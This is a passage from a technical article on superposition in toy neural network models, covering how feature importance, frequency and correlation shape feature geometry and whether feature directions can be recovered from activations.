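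The same sum explains why the antiprism appears and the cube does not, although both have D = 3/8. In a cube, each corner has three neighbours at dot product 1/3, so the total is 8 × 3 × 0.111 ≈ 2.67. Turning the top face by 45 degrees gives the antiprism and reduces the total to 8 × 2 × (0.333² + 0.138²) ≈ 2.08. Dropping two of the eight features and arranging the other six as an octahedron would give a total of 2, so at zero bias the antiprism is slightly worse than storing fewer features.

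Sparsity matters because the pentagon does worse than the pairs on inputs with two active features. The sums below are for five features in the plane, averaged over values between 0 and 1, still with unit lengths and zero bias.

| Arrangement | L_1 (one active) | L_2 (two active) |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.318 | 2.24 |
| Two pairs, fifth feature dropped | 0.333 | 2.00 |

L_1 has weight p(1 − p)⁴ in the loss and L_2 has weight p²(1 − p)³. If we ignore inputs with three or more active features, the pentagon and the pairs have equal total loss at p ≈ 0.06. The pentagon has the lower loss below that value, and the pairs do above it. A small change in p can therefore make the best arrangement jump directly from one shape to another. In the earlier five-feature example, where importances differed, the trained model had already formed its pentagon at p = 0.1, so the zero-bias sum evidently understates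 how well a pentagon can perform.

### What a negative bias changes

The negative bias cuts off weak false readings, and longer columns compensate for its effect on true ones. The true reading of an active feature at value 1 is |w_i|² + b_i. For a pentagon with squared length 1.447 and bias −0.447, this reading is exactly 1, and the neighbours' readings are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, so no interference remains.

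But smaller values now come out too low, with 0.5 read as 0.28 and anything below 0.31 read as zero. These errors at intermediate values limit how many features can be packed together. If features were only ever on or off, the errors would not matter, and the same method would let a network read any number of directions around a circle, as long as only one feature was active at a time.

When several features are active at once, their interference adds up, which limits the trick even for on-off features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a network of this form can still identify exactly which features are active, with high probability, when the expected number of active features is up to order m/log n. Their theorem requires a suitable bias and a W that is nearly a tight frame with small overlaps. It does not establish that training finds such weights.

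*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a closed formula for the toy model's loss in the plane, with continuous feature values. The formula applies in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. For the pentagon, the best column length is 1.170 and the best bias is −0.282. A feature at value 1 then reads 1.09, and each neighbour reads 0.14 instead of the earlier 0.31. In the units of the sums above, the pentagon's loss falls from 0.955 to 0.237, so its narrow advantage over two pairs and a dropped feature grows to a factor of about four.

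The hexagon gains even more. Its best length is 1.321 and its best bias is −0.618. The comparison for six features, with Chen and colleagues' values converted to the same units, becomes:

| Six features in the plane | Unit lengths, zero bias | Best lengths and biases for the stored features |
|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, two features dropped | 2 | 2 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.955 | 1.237 |
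| Hexagon | 3 | 0.867 |

So the zero-bias sum gives the wrong answer for six features. In the sparse limit, the hexagon is clearly better than the pentagon. Giving the dropped feature a positive bias, so that it outputs its average value, lowers the pentagon's total only to 1.11, so the hexagon is still better.

### Why six features often stop at a pentagon anyway

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless note that their models do not embed six independent features as a hexagon. This may be because, at the sparsities they used, inputs with two active features gave the hexagon a higher loss than it has in the sparse limit, or because training fails to find the hexagon.

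Chen and colleagues' theory allows for the second explanation. They prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners, whether or not they include every feature, are critical points of the loss, where its slope is zero in every direction. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it can linger at such a point even if a better arrangement exists elsewhere.

If the dropped feature's column is short enough and its bias is negative, its output is zero on every input. Small changes to its column or bias then leave the loss unchanged, so training gets no signal to bring the feature back.

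Chen and colleagues trained models with six features on 1,000 data points, starting some runs near a square and others from various arrangements. The loss repeatedly levelled off at the values of known critical points and then dropped. Squares turned into pentagons, but the team never observed a pentagon turning into a hexagon. They allow that this may happen rarely.

They also sampled from the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over all settings of W and b that favours settings that fit the data well. This sampling does not depend on whether gradient descent can get from one shape to another. Here the probability did shift from pentagons to hexagons, once the data set reached 600 to 700 points. With less data, pentagons were more probable despite their higher loss, because a pentagon leaves the sixth column of W and its bias largely free, so many more parameter settings produce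 one.

The experiments in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* support this. Most runs with six features ended in a pentagon, but some random seeds gave a hexagon. In one pentagon run, the researcher replaced the starting weights of the feature the model had failed to learn with that feature's starting weights from a hexagon run. With nothing else changed, the model learned a hexagon. The optimiser also affected the outcome. The overall size of W (the square root of the summed squared column lengths) was about 2.5 for pentagons and 3 for hexagons. Chen and colleagues' best lengths give 2.6 and 3.2 in the sparse limit, close enough to suggest that these runs found nearly the same solutions. This is informal work on a handful of runs, but the swapped weights are good evidence that whether a model learns a pentagon can depend on its starting weights.

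The zero-bias sum therefore does not rule out a hexagon in the plane as a trained model's shape, and finding a pentagon does not prove that five features was the best the network could achieve.

### Other activation functions

The argument for pairs and simplices depends on the ReLU discarding negative readings. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses a version of the model in which superposition reduces the loss for a different reason. This version replaces the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, has no bias, and makes feature values positive or negative with equal probability. An odd power keeps the sign of a reading, so a negative false reading is as harmful as a positive one, and opposite pairs have no advantage. Superposition helps here because the power shrinks small numbers. With q = 3, a false reading of 0.3 becomes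 0.027, while a true reading of 1 stays at 1.

Upper and lower bounds have been proved for how much the best W can reduce the loss, compared with a network that always outputs zero. Without overlap between features, the reduction is of order pm. With superposition it can be of order p m^q, provided that p is at most about m^(−q) and there are more than m^q features. For q = 3 and m = 10, that is a hundred times more, apart from constant factors that the theorem does not specify. The upper and lower bounds agree in this very sparse range, and numerical optimisation with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 dimensions gave the predicted dependence on p. For less sparse features the bounds no longer agree, and the true rate is unknown.

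The weights in their proof are m^q unit vectors in m dimensions that all overlap slightly, with no dot product larger than a constant divided by √m. This arrangement is very different from a collection of pentagons and pairs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct it using the theory of finite fields, and they doubt that gradient descent would converge to anything so highly structured.

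## How importance, frequency and correlation change the arrangement

The shapes described so far come from features that are equally important, equally frequent and independent of each other. Elhage and colleagues expect features in real networks to be less uniform, and say they are far from a full theory of non-uniform features. The smallest unequal case can still be solved by hand.

### Two features in one dimension

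Let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance r. Each is active with probability p and takes values between 0 and 1, as before. The network has a single dimension, so it can either store both features as an opposite pair, W = [1, −1], or store one and drop the other.

With the pair and zero bias, the outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1), which are wrong only when both features are active. Each error then equals the smaller of the two values. For example, if x_1 is larger, the network outputs x_1 − x_2 for feature 1 and zero for feature 2, so both errors equal x_2. The mean square of the smaller value is 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + r)p²/6.

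If the network stores only feature 1, the best it can do for feature 2 is to output the average, p/2, through the bias. The loss is then r times the variance of x_2, or r(p/3 − p²/4). For r up to 1, the pair has the lower loss when

p < 4r/(2 + 5r).

The limit is 4/7 for equally important features, and it falls to 0.16 when feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1. For r above 1 the network should drop feature 1 instead, and the limit becomes 4/(5 + 2r), which is 0.16 again at r = 10. (On-off features have a different limit. If the network outputs the average of the dropped feature, the limit for equal importances is 1/3. The limit of one half given earlier assumed an output of zero.)

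Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram showing this model's best solution for each combination of r and p, with r from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. For the theoretical version, they compared the losses of the three solutions above. For the empirical version, they trained ten models at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. Both diagrams have a region for each solution, and the best weights change abruptly at the borders because two loss curves cross there.

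The trained diagram is blurry where the three regions meet, and Tom McGrath's exact solution of the model without biases, which Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper, explains why. The best weights are often not exactly 1 and −1, and they change smoothly with sparsity. At r = 0.1 and p = 0.16, for example, the pair and the single feature tie. But shortening the second column to about 0.84, with everything else fixed, lowers the pair's loss by about 5 percent, so pairs remain better slightly beyond the calculated border. McGrath also found combinations of r and p where the loss has two separate minima. Training can reach the better one from far fewer starting points than the worse one, so a single run near a border is weak evidence about which arrangement is best.

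A pair also limits which decoders can recover the features well. Shi and colleagues measure this with R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder recovers. For two sparse features in one dimension, R² approaches 1 with a ReLU decoder but cannot exceed 1/2 with any linear decoder. By the formulas above, R² with the ReLU is already about 0.95 at p = 0.1.

### Which features share first

With three features in two dimensions, the network can now give an important feature its own dimension without dropping an ordinary one. Suppose two features have importance 1 and the third has importance r. If r is below 1, the third feature shares a dimension under the same condition as before, and the network drops it if that condition fails. If r is above 1, the third feature has its own dimension at every sparsity, and the other two form a pair once p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues compared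 these arrangements in a second phase diagram, but left the triangle out of the theoretical version.

The same reasoning applies to the model with 20 features in 5 dimensions, where each feature is 30 percent less important than the one before. The five most important features each start with their own dimension. Pairing feature 6 with feature 5 does the least harm, because feature 5 is the least important of the five. Adding feature 7 then moves feature 4 into the shared dimensions too, and so on.

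| Feature added | Feature that loses its own dimension | Worthwhile when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.07 |

Elhage and colleagues saw this order in training. Superposition began with the less important features, in opposite pairs, and gradually spread to the most important ones. At high sparsity, every stored feature shared dimensions with others. This sharing involved positive interference and negative biases, which the table leaves out.

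With unit lengths and zero bias, two pairs have a total loss of p²/6 times the sum of all four importances, however the four features are matched. Importance determines which features share a dimension, but something else, such as correlation, has to determine how those features are paired.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general account of the same trade-off. It treats D_i as a resource, with a total of m for the network to divide among its features. At the best solution, a small increase in D_i reduces the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions with others. A feature for which the reduction would be larger gets a full dimension, and one for which it would be smaller gets nothing.

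They solve this exactly for a different network, which squares its hidden values and has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, where the weights v_i act as importances. Features with v_i above some level λ get their own dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. The kurtosis k measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare large values, and it rises with sparsity. If k is 3 or less, no features share dimensions. If each feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then k = 1.8/p. Sharing therefore begins below p = 0.6, close to the ReLU model's threshold of 4/7. At p = 0.1, features that share dimensions can differ in importance by up to a factor of 8.5.

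Scherlis and colleagues found that, with six features and three neurons, a feature 2.5 times as important as the rest keeps its own dimension at any sparsity. This result does not carry over to the ReLU model with two features, where the pair is the better arrangement for any r above zero once p is small enough. Kshitij Sachan replicated the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues and reported that they look quite different with other activation functions.

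### Five features of decreasing importance

Elhage and colleagues used five features of differing importance to show the arrangement in the plane changing from a right angle to two pairs to a pentagon. On dense data the model kept the two most important features, and at 80 percent sparsity it kept all but the least important, arranged in two pairs.

The pair formula is consistent with the middle stage. At p = 0.2, the fourth feature is worth storing if it is at least 13 percent as important as the first. In these runs, importance mainly determined which features were in the shape and had little visible effect on the kind of shape.

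### One feature that is rarer than the rest

Frequency works differently from importance. If both features in the one-dimensional model have importance 1 but are active with probabilities p_1 and p_2, storing both gives a loss of p_1p_2/3, and dropping feature 2 gives a loss of p_2/3 − p_2²/4. Storing both is therefore better when p_1 is below 1 − 3p_2/4, a limit that rises towards 1 as feature 2 becomes rarer. A rarer feature 2 brings less benefit but also collides with feature 1 less often, and the two effects cancel.

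They do not cancel in a pentagon. There, the four common features cause false readings even when they are active alone, no matter how rare the fifth feature is.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with five equally important features in two dimensions, setting p = 0.05 for four of them and varying the frequency of the fifth. The other directions moved away from the fifth as it became more frequent and closer to it as it became rarer. The pentagon stretched smoothly until the fifth feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Then the best solution jumped to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature at zero. Some runs stopped in the worse arrangement, so the researchers could plot the losses of both shapes on either side of the jump and confirm that the curves cross.

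A rough estimate puts the jump later. In the sparse limit, a regular pentagon with the best lengths and biases has a loss of 0.237, or about 0.047 per feature. If the fifth feature is q times as frequent as the others, the pentagon's loss is 0.047(4 + q), and the loss from dropping that feature is q. The two are equal at q ≈ 0.2, when the fifth feature is about five times rarer than the others, and stretching the pentagon would delay the jump further. But at p = 0.05 some inputs have two active features, and these count against the pentagon, which probably explains why the jump came sooner.

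### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Correlation can change the best arrangement even when features have equal importance and frequency. The table gives the loss for two features of importance 1 in one dimension, each active with probability p.

| Arrangement | Independent | Always active together | Never active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite, W = [1, −1] | p²/3 | p/3 | 0 |
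| One stored, the other at its average | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Merged, both columns 0.71 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p/3 |

Two features that never occur together can share a dimension as an opposite pair without error. For features that always occur together, an opposite pair is the worst of the three choices and merging them is the best. If they are merged, the network outputs the average of their two values for both features, which is a reasonable estimate when both are active.

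Elhage and colleagues ran experiments that gave the features more room. In their correlated sets, a single random draw made all the features active or inactive together, but each feature's value was independent. In their anticorrelated sets, at most one feature was active at a time. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the trained models placed the members of each pair at right angles, where they do not interfere. With two anticorrelated pairs, the models placed the members of each pair opposite each other.

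Three correlated pairs in two dimensions are too many to put every pair at right angles. In sparse data, these six features, unlike six independent ones, formed a hexagon, in which the members of each pair were neighbours, 60 degrees apart. As the data became denser, the pairs merged one after another:

| Activation probability (approximate) | Result for three correlated pairs |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | hexagon, no pair merged |
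| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above 0.5 | closest to principal component analysis |

A merged pair of features shares a single direction, their first principal component. The network discards the difference between their values and keeps only the sum x_1 + x_2 along that direction, so it is impossible to tell from the hidden activations that there were two features.

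Larger sets can avoid this. In a model with 10 dimensions and two sets of 10 correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, and all the substantial overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. When only one set is active, the model has hardly any superposition, so the active features' directions are linearly independent, as the older vertex-finding theorems require. But the features in a set are always active together, so there are no pure samples of them.

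Correlation also affects what models learn partway through training. With two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, models first learned something close to the principal components and then moved to a better arrangement, most often an octahedron whose opposite corners belonged to different sets. If training stops too early, a model can therefore appear to have merged features that it would later have separated.

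### Clusters and circles in text

In the correlated sets above, features appear all together or not at all. Correlations between words in real text vary in strength. For example, "January" appears more often with "February" than with "August". Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on this kind of data and found arrangements that pairs and polytopes do not explain.

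Their explanation begins with a network without the ReLU. Such a network learns a matrix WᵀW that projects the input onto its m main directions of variation. If all the variation in the data lies in those m directions, the projection leaves the input unchanged (after subtracting averages), so

x_i = |w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j.

A column with length below 1 gives too low a reading for its own feature, and interference from the other features makes up exactly the difference. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. It requires a few patterns to account for most of the co-occurrence. In Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs, the difference between the two features also accounted for a substantial share of the variance, so a projection that discarded this difference made the features indistinguishable.

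One test of this idea used 12 on-off features arranged in a circle, like the months. Each sample was assigned a point on the circle, and features near that point were more likely to be active. With fewer than 6 hidden dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. With 6 to 10 dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features fit without positive overlap, so the network switched to pairs as soon as they could hold all the features.

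Next, Prieto and colleagues removed common function words from a Wikipedia corpus, took the 10,000 most frequent remaining words, and recorded which appeared in each passage. With 200 hidden dimensions, words on related subjects clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The penalty favours constructive interference because a projection needs a total squared column length of only m, while opposite pairs need about 1 per feature. For 12 features in a circle in the plane, the linear solution has columns of length 0.41, so a cutoff tuned to unit lengths could misclassify these features as half dropped by the network.

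In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in the first two principal components of their columns, and "Christmas" pointed towards December. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, far above the limit of 1/2 for an opposite pair. So recovering the months did not depend on the ReLU, even though the network had one.

Other words in the same kind of model did need the ReLU. At 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues counted 4,073 such words and 522 that a linear decoder could recover. Reconstructing some words depended on both the ReLU and related words. For example, the network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only active word. Related words in the same passage raised its R² above 0.5, and the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false readings when those words appeared without it. Clusters can also contain words that the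 network reconstructs badly, so a word's sensible position among related words does not show that the network has stored it well.

Prieto and colleagues leave open exactly when each mechanism dominates. They also show that a circle can form without correlation. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranged the numbers in a circle, although no two of them were correlated, because it used their sines and cosines to compute the answer. The features are the sine and the cosine, and the points around the circle are values of those two features, so a method that returned each point as a separate feature would be wrong.

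There is some evidence that image features cluster too. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) compares directions learned from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with random directions. Directions for attributes that often occur together, such as "shiny" and "metal", overlapped more than random directions, and so did those for attributes of the same kind, such as colours. But the comparison uses absolute values, so it does not distinguish features placed side by side from ones placed opposite each other.

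### What an observer can still assume

When features are unequal, the exact angles and D values in the table of shapes are no longer reliable. A stretched pentagon has five different directions and no single value of D, and a short column may belong to a feature that the network reconstructs well by using neighbouring features.

When features differ in importance and frequency, the limit of 2m directions without positive overlap still holds. Such directions also still divide into simplices and linearly independent blocks, because both proofs use only the signs of the dot products. It is therefore reasonable to expect opposite pairs and distorted triangles for independent features that are only moderately sparse.

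Positive overlap between features that occur together can lower the loss, so correlated features may be represented at acute angles, even in a model with room for antipodal pairs. An observer who has only the activations does not know which features are correlated, and so cannot rule out such angles. The observer also cannot infer the number of features from the number of directions, because the network may have dropped some features and merged others, and collecting more activations will not recover them.

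## First check: do the feature directions surround the origin?

A triangle's cone has no edges to find because its three directions add up to zero, which makes the cone the whole plane. Since w_1 + w_2 = −w_3, an input with features 1 and 2 equally active produces an activation that points opposite to w_3, and the same is true of the other two pairs.

The general argument is nearly as short. Suppose that the directions span the space and satisfy

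λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2 + … + λ_n w_n = 0

with every λ_i positive. Rearranging this gives −w_i as a combination of the other directions with positive weights. Any vector v is a linear combination of the directions, perhaps with some negative coefficients, and we can replace each negative term with positive amounts of the other directions. So v is in the cone, and the cone is the whole space. In two or more dimensions the whole space has no extreme rays, since every ray in it is a sum of two others.

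The converse also holds. If the cone is the whole space, it contains every −w_i, so each −w_i is a non-negative combination of the directions. If we move each −w_i to the other side and add the n equations, we get a relation in which every coefficient is at least 1. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (Mondal, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof and shows that both conditions are equivalent to the origin lying strictly inside the convex hull of the directions, which is what "surrounding the origin" means here.

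Mathematicians now call a set of vectors whose cone is the whole space a positive spanning set. Chandler Davis, who worked out the theory in 1954, showed that a minimal one, from which no vector can be removed, has between m + 1 and 2m vectors. *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026), which credits Davis and McKinney (1962), states that a minimal set of 2m vectors consists of opposite pairs along m independent lines. Since at least m + 1 vectors are needed, feature directions can surround the origin only when there is superposition.

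### Which arrangements surround the origin

Summing each row of WᵀW is a quick check for a trained toy model. The sum of row i is the dot product of w_i with the sum of all the directions, so if every row sums to zero, the directions do too. A row for the pentagon sums to 1 + 2 × 0.309 − 2 × 0.809 = 0. A row for the antiprism sums to 1 + 2 × 0.333 + 2 × 0.138 − 0.333 − 2 × 0.805, which is zero apart from rounding. The pair, triangle and tetrahedron also pass, so all five shapes surround the origin, as do the feature directions of any model made up entirely of these shapes.

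The directions in an irregular shape can surround the origin without adding up to zero, because the weights λ_i can differ. In the plane, directions surround the origin whenever every gap between neighbours is smaller than 180 degrees. A moderately stretched pentagon is therefore no easier for the observer than a regular one.

Feature directions with the same D values may or may not surround the origin. Mondal and colleagues project the four axes of four-dimensional space in two ways. Removing the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) gives a tetrahedron around the origin. Removing (1, 1, −1, −1) gives four vectors of the same length, again with D = 3/4, but they satisfy w_1 + w_2 = w_3 + w_4, and no combination with all weights positive sums to zero. These vectors are the slanted edges of the square pyramid from the first section, which vertex finding can recover. The pairwise cosines distinguish the two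 arrangements. All six are −1/3 in the tetrahedron, but four are +1/3 in the pyramid. The toy model's loss penalises positive overlap, so it favours the tetrahedron, which is the worse case for vertex finding.

For models that pack in too many features to form neat shapes, random directions offer a rough guide. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System*, quote a formula for the probability that n random directions in m dimensions surround the origin:

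1 − 2^(1−n) Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} C(n − 1, k),

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. At n = 2m the probability is exactly one half. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, as in Bal's largest model, the chance of not surrounding the origin is less than one in 10²³. Trained directions are not random, but the loss tends to spread them out, which should make a one-sided arrangement even less likely.

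### Lost values and lost directions

Let the triangle have w_1 = (0, 1), w_2 = (0.87, −0.5) and w_3 = (−0.87, −0.5). The feature values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) both produce the activation (0.17, 0.3). They differ by 0.3 in every entry, just as the dark red and the salmon pink that coincided earlier differed by 2/3. Even an observer who knows W exactly cannot tell from the activation which input produced it.

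Wang and colleagues prove that when the values need only be non-negative, this happens to every input once the directions surround the origin. One can always add a multiple of the λ_i to the values without changing the activation.

The values may not be unique even when all the directions lie on one side of the origin. In the square pyramid, the values (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) give the same activation. Wang and colleagues show that when there are more features than dimensions, non-negativity alone can determine the values of every input with up to k active features only if m is at least 2k + 1. Three dimensions are therefore enough for one active feature but not for two.

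An observer who requires only non-negative values also cannot distinguish the true triangle from a rotated one. When the triangle is rotated by any angle, its three new directions divide the plane into three sectors, and every activation is a non-negative combination of the two directions bordering its sector. For example, the reversed triangle −w_1, −w_2, −w_3 reproduces the activation above with the values (0, 0.2, 0.4).

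Even the number of features cannot be recovered from the data. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that m + 1 directions with non-negative values can reproduce any data in m dimensions. The construction uses m independent directions and the negative of their sum. These m + 1 directions sum to zero, so adding the same constant to all their values leaves the activation unchanged, and a large enough constant makes every value non-negative. Four directions can therefore perfectly fit data from the eight features of a three-dimensional antiprism.

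Minimising reconstruction error has the same problem. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate what they call feature vanishing with the feature values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). If the sparse autoencoder's weights match the true triangle, its latents are (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three active features disappear. They also state that these weights minimise the reconstruction loss for polygons at any sparsity, provided the autoencoder has at least n latents and no sparsity penalty. This cannot be right for a triangle with four latents, because latents along two perpendicular axes and their opposites reconstruct every activation in the plane exactly, whereas the true triangle turns the activation (0.17, 0.3) into (0, 0.3).

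### A lone feature beside an antipodal pair

In some models, the feature directions surround the origin in only part of the space. Let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (−1, 0) be an antipodal pair, and let w_3 = (0, 1) be a feature with its own dimension. The cone they generate is the upper half-plane, whose boundary is the horizontal line, so the observer can find the axis of the pair.

The direction of the lone feature, w_3, is harder to determine. Any vector (a, 1) fits the data as well as (0, 1), because the pair can make up the horizontal difference. For instance, the activation (0.2, 0.5) is 0.5 of (0, 1) plus 0.2 of w_1, but it is also 0.5 of (1, 1) plus 0.3 of w_2. The data therefore determine w_3 only up to adding a multiple of the pair's direction. They do determine the value of feature 3, up to scale, as the height of the activation above the line.

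The same reasoning applies to larger models without positive overlap, whose features form simplices and linearly independent blocks. The simplices together fill a subspace in which the cone has no edges. Projecting the activations onto the perpendicular subspace removes the simplices and leaves an ordinary cone, whose edges point along the remaining features. These edges match the true feature directions because the blocks are perpendicular in these toy models. This step relies on knowing how such models arrange their features, since tilted directions would fit the activations equally well.

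### A bounded hull still has corners

Feature values in the toy model never exceed 1, so the activations stay in a bounded region even if the cone is the whole space. A bounded region always has corners, but they might not correspond to features.

To go as far as possible in some direction u, turn every feature with a positive dot product with u up to 1 and set the rest to zero. If every combination of features occurs, the corners of the hull are the sums obtained this way. A single feature is therefore a corner only if some u has a positive dot product with w_i and a negative one with every other direction. Working this out for regular shapes with unit lengths gives:

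| Arrangement | Corners of the full hull | Are single features corners? |
|---|---|---|
| One antipodal pair | 2 single features | yes |
| Two perpendicular pairs | 4 sums of two | no, they are midpoints of the sides |
| Triangle | 3 single features, 3 sums of two | yes |
| Tetrahedron | 4 single features, 6 sums of two, 4 sums of three | yes |
| Pentagon | 5 sums of two, 5 sums of three | no |
| Square antiprism | 58 sums of three to five | no |

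In the pentagon, the corners are 1.62 from the origin and the single features are 1 from it, so the features are well inside the hull. The same problem occurs in any model with several perpendicular blocks that each surround the origin. No vector u can have a negative dot product with every direction in another block, because those directions cancel out.

The triangle's hull is a regular hexagon, and its three spurious vertices are as far from the origin as the three real ones. Turning the hexagon by 60 degrees leaves it unchanged, so we cannot tell from its shape which three vertices are the features. The reversed feature directions also fit every activation with values between 0 and 1. We can replace each original value x_i with 1 − x_i, because the feature directions add up to zero. The same substitution works for all five regular shapes.

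How often each corner appears distinguishes the two explanations. In the reversed triangle, an input with only feature 1 active becomes an input with two features active at equal values. If at most one feature is active at a time, there are no spurious corners, and the hull of the data is the polytope of the feature directions, with every feature at a corner. The hull of a real sample lies between this hull and the full one, depending on the sparsity.

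### ReLU activations and limits on active features

In many networks, unlike in the toy model, the collected activations have already passed through a ReLU. They lie in the positive orthant, so their cone has edges.

The edges may still be wrong. Applying a ReLU to each coordinate of the triangle turns w_1 into (0, 1), w_2 into (0.87, 0) and w_3 into (0, 0). The cone is now the upper-right quadrant, with the coordinate axes as its edges. One edge is feature 1, the other is a distorted version of feature 2, and feature 3 has disappeared. A network trained with a ReLU on its hidden layer would learn different weights. Elhage and colleagues argue that an activation function there encourages features to line up with the axes, which would help the observer, but they stress that this alignment is not guaranteed.

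Limiting the number of active features also rules out some competing explanations. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that, for a known triangle, allowing at most two active features makes the feature values unique. The activation (0.17, 0.3) must then come from the values (0.4, 0.2, 0). But the directions remain unknown, because the rotated triangles also need only two active features at a time.

To identify the directions, an observer needs the limit on simultaneously active features to be smaller than the number of dimensions. If only one feature is active at a time, all the data lie on n rays, which an observer can identify even if they surround the origin. *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing* (2009) describes using this approach to separate mixed signals by clustering the samples to estimate each direction individually.

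A tetrahedron in three dimensions still allows recovery when two features are active at a time. Each pair of features spans a flat sector, so the data lie on six sectors rather than filling the space. These sectors meet only at the origin and along the feature directions, with three sectors meeting along each direction. Enough samples on every sector therefore make it possible to find the four directions, even though the cone has no edges.

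The best-known general theorems guarantee recovery in fewer cases. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparse data determine both the directions and the values. According to the summary in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018), the number of active features must be less than half the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of directions. That set has three members in a triangle or pentagon and four in a tetrahedron or antiprism, so the theorem covers only one active feature in each. It never covers an antipodal pair, because it allows negative values, which makes w and −w count as the same direction.

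These theorems also need many samples for every possible set of active features. Cohen and Gillis reduce the number needed for models without superposition, and correct an earlier claim that set it too low. Their counterexample has nine activations in three dimensions, three on each of three planes, that fit two different sets of directions. Random samples would almost never line up this way. Cohen and Gillis leave the extension to superposition and non-negative values for future work.

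### Rescaling and centring the data

Dividing each activation by its length, a routine preprocessing step, does not change the cone, so it does not affect whether the cone has edges. But it can spoil the vertex finding that follows, because it puts every activation on a sphere, where each one becomes a corner of the hull. In the two-feature example without superposition, the mixture (0.6, 0.2) moves to (0.95, 0.32) and becomes a spurious vertex. The earlier division by the sum of the coordinates kept the mixture between the two features.

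Subtracting the mean does more damage, because it creates the problem the check is meant to detect. The centred activations add up to zero, so they surround the origin of the space they span, by the argument at the start of this section. In the two-feature example at p = 0.1, the mean is (0.05, 0.05) and the empty input moves to (−0.05, −0.05). The quadrant's two edges no longer start at the origin, and the cone of the centred data is the whole plane.

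Other shifts can hide the problem. Adding (5, 5) to every activation from the triangle puts all the data in the upper-right quadrant. The cone now has two edges, but they are the lines from the origin that just touch the shifted hexagon, and their directions depend on the shift.

The check therefore needs the original activations, with the empty input at zero. If the data are already centred, the empty input is often easy to find because it is the only point that repeats. With 60 stored features and p = 0.01, about 55 percent of the activations coincide there, except for small shifts caused by features the model has dropped.

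### A test for a half-space

Gillis and Kumar's test looks for a vector z such that

z · h_j ≥ 1 for every non-zero activation h_j.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. A solution exists exactly when all the non-zero activations lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin. If a solution z exists, dividing each activation by z · h_j puts all the data on the flat slice required for the search for extreme rays.

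If there is no solution, the cone may be the whole space or only contain a line, as in the half-plane example. A small extension distinguishes these cases. Give each activation a score s_j and solve

maximise Σ_j s_j, subject to z · h_j ≥ s_j and 0 ≤ s_j ≤ 1.

An activation gets a score of 1 if some vector z puts it strictly on the positive side without putting any other activation on the negative side. All other activations get 0. Adding the vectors z that work for different activations gives one vector that works for all of them, and scaling it up brings each of their scores to 1.

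| Scores | What they mean | What the observer can do |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | the cone is on one side of the origin | look for its edges |
| some 1, some 0 | the cone contains a line or a larger subspace | project out the span of the activations with score 0, then look for edges |
| all 0 | the activations surround the origin in the space they span | use bounded values or sparsity instead |

A single input with only a dropped feature active produces a very short activation that could change the result. Treating very short activations as zero avoids this. Dividing the others by their lengths before running the program keeps the numbers in a convenient range without changing the exact answer.

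A small sample can also pass by accident. If feature 3 of a triangle never occurs in the data, the remaining activations fill a 120-degree cone and all the scores are 1. The two edges are real features, but nothing in the data shows that a third exists. At p = 0.01, a given feature is missing from a sample of 100 inputs about 37 percent of the time.

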